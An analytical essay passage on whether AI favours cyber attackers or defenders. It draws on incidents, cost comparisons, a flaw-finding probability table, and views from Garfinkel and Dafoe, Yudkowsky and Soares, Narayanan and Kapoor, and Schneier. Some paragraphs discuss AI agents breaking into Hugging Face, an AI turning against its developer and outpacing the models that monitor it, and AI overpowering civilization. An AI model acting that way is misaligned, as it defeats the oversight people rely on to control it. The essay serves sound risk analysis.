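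A staged defence can fail because its stages become easy for the attacker, or because the attacker finds a route that nobody has listed. Most single stages of an intrusion have a result that software can check, such as whether a login worked, and models improve fastest on tasks like that. Choosing a new plan for a whole campaign, or judging whether one would work, is closer to the tasks where METR found models weak. Today's models may therefore be better at getting through known stages than at finding unlisted routes, though the hypotheses and experiments on Zero Energy suggest that they are getting better at finding routes too.

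### Who has the better model

The lag helps defenders only if they use the extra months. Anthropic tried to ensure this in April 2026 by giving 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compared these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws in their software, or 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants, and disclosing a flaw doesn't necessarily prevent a break-in, so it is hard to tell even from the 40% figure how much safer the firms became.

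Publishing a fix for a flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a better model finds the flaw first, but must then get the fix to every user before an attacker with a worse model can learn from it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that it is no longer possible to restrict strong offensive models to well-meaning users. But CAISI found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models, which suggests that restrictions still give defenders some time.

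Even with equal models, the defender may have to spend far more. Withers (2025) warns in *Tipping the Scales* that defenders may be unable to afford the most capable AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, testing a thousand systems would cost the defender $168,000, while an attacker could target one of them for $168. Withers adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when an AI makes a mistake. He still considers the net advantage "not predetermined", since research and policy can influence it.

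The gap that matters is the attacker's lead over the defenders it faces. By the same rough conversion, an attacker improving at METR's pace would go from parity to the 1,140-point lead in a little over three years if no defender improved. If defenders used models six months ahead of the attacker's, and used them well, the attacker would never gain that lead.

When the attacker is the AI itself, the defender is the one who lags. A model that turned against its developer could be the most capable one anywhere, and the developer would have to monitor it with older models, weaker ones or copies of the same one. In July 2026, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model. Early access for trusted firms would not reduce this lag.

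### When both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that equal growth on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and one of their examples was the search for flaws in software.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws. The attacker and the defender independently find the same share of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

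| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The attacker rarely finds anything when both sides search badly, but almost certainly finds something the defender missed when both search moderately well. When both search thoroughly, the defender misses hardly anything. The two sides are equally skilled in every row of the table, so a rating based on skill alone would show no lead for either.

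A better model lets the defender find a larger share of the flaws sooner. If the attacker finds half the flaws, its chance of getting in falls to 64% when the defender finds 90% of them and to about 10% when the defender finds 99%. The defender would also benefit if both sides used similar models that tend to miss the same flaws, because the attacker would mostly find flaws the defender had already repaired.

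The table's results depend heavily on defenders making repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A hospital running old software that nobody updates will keep finding few of its flaws while attackers find more. If attackers find half of its 20 flaws and it finds 1%, they are almost certain to get in. New programs also bring new flaws, so a defender that adds code faster than it can check it may never reach the bottom rows of the table.

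The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with some, such as missiles, likely to favour the attacker as investment grows. It adds that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. Defenders can patch a software flaw, but they can't quickly fix a biological vulnerability in everyone, so a defender with the better model could still lose.

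### What the disagreement is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put most weight on the possibility that the defender has listed the wrong stages. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a far more intelligent AI would win by means its opponents couldn't name beforehand. They compare those opponents to the Aztecs, who could not have included guns in their plans when the first Spanish ships arrived, and to an amateur chess player, who can be sure of losing to an engine without being able to predict a single move. On this view, asking for the exact sequence of stages misses the point, because anyone who could supply it would be as capable as the AI.

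The argument doesn't depend on retries, so it is hard to test with anything less capable than the AI it describes. It is strongest where people understand the world poorly, as with much of biology and the inner workings of AI models, and weaker where the defender controls the rules. Smerdon's 5–1 result also shows that knowing who would win an even game isn't enough to predict who will win an uneven one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a human with an extra knight is safe only because the engine has to keep playing chess.

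People also disagree about how soon such a gap might open. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra expects that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article also describes a METR study that concluded AI development at Anthropic was already going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Even if defenders got the same acceleration a few months later, the gap could grow very large in the meantime.

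In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which AI pulls ahead of everyone. They think AI's large lead over humans in games like chess is unusual, and that people working with ordinary tools and AI will stay competitive at most tasks that matter. They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people give it. They recommend several layers of protection, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, along with *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

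Resilience has a large advantage over a list of stages because the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's route. A company with offline copies of its data can restore them after an intrusion that nobody foresaw. The layers are more exposed to a single cause that makes several of them fail together, and permissions offer little protection if people keep widening them to get more work out of the AI. But resilience works only if something is left to recover with, so it suits attacks on companies and power grids better than a pandemic, or an AI that has taken control of the institutions that would organise the recovery.

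Many security practitioners expect the old principles to still apply when attacks are faster. OpenAI's report on the July intrusion and Unit 42's on the Cairn campaign both take this view, and the record mostly supports it so far, since attackers gained most of their access through reused passwords, excessive permissions and missing updates. If attackers keep relying on these weaknesses, defenders know what to fix, and their main problem is fixing it quickly enough. But past intrusions can't show much about attackers far more capable than any so far. An attacker with easy routes has no reason to look for unfamiliar ones, so the lack of unfamiliar methods may be due more to weak targets than to attackers' limited abilities.

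Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron were more worried in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. They feared that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers, who need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They also sketched how defenders might catch up, first by finding flaws faster, then by making the search routine, then by building it into software development, and finally by running networks that repair themselves. They called all of this speculation and thought the greatest surprise might come from paths "we can't imagine yet".
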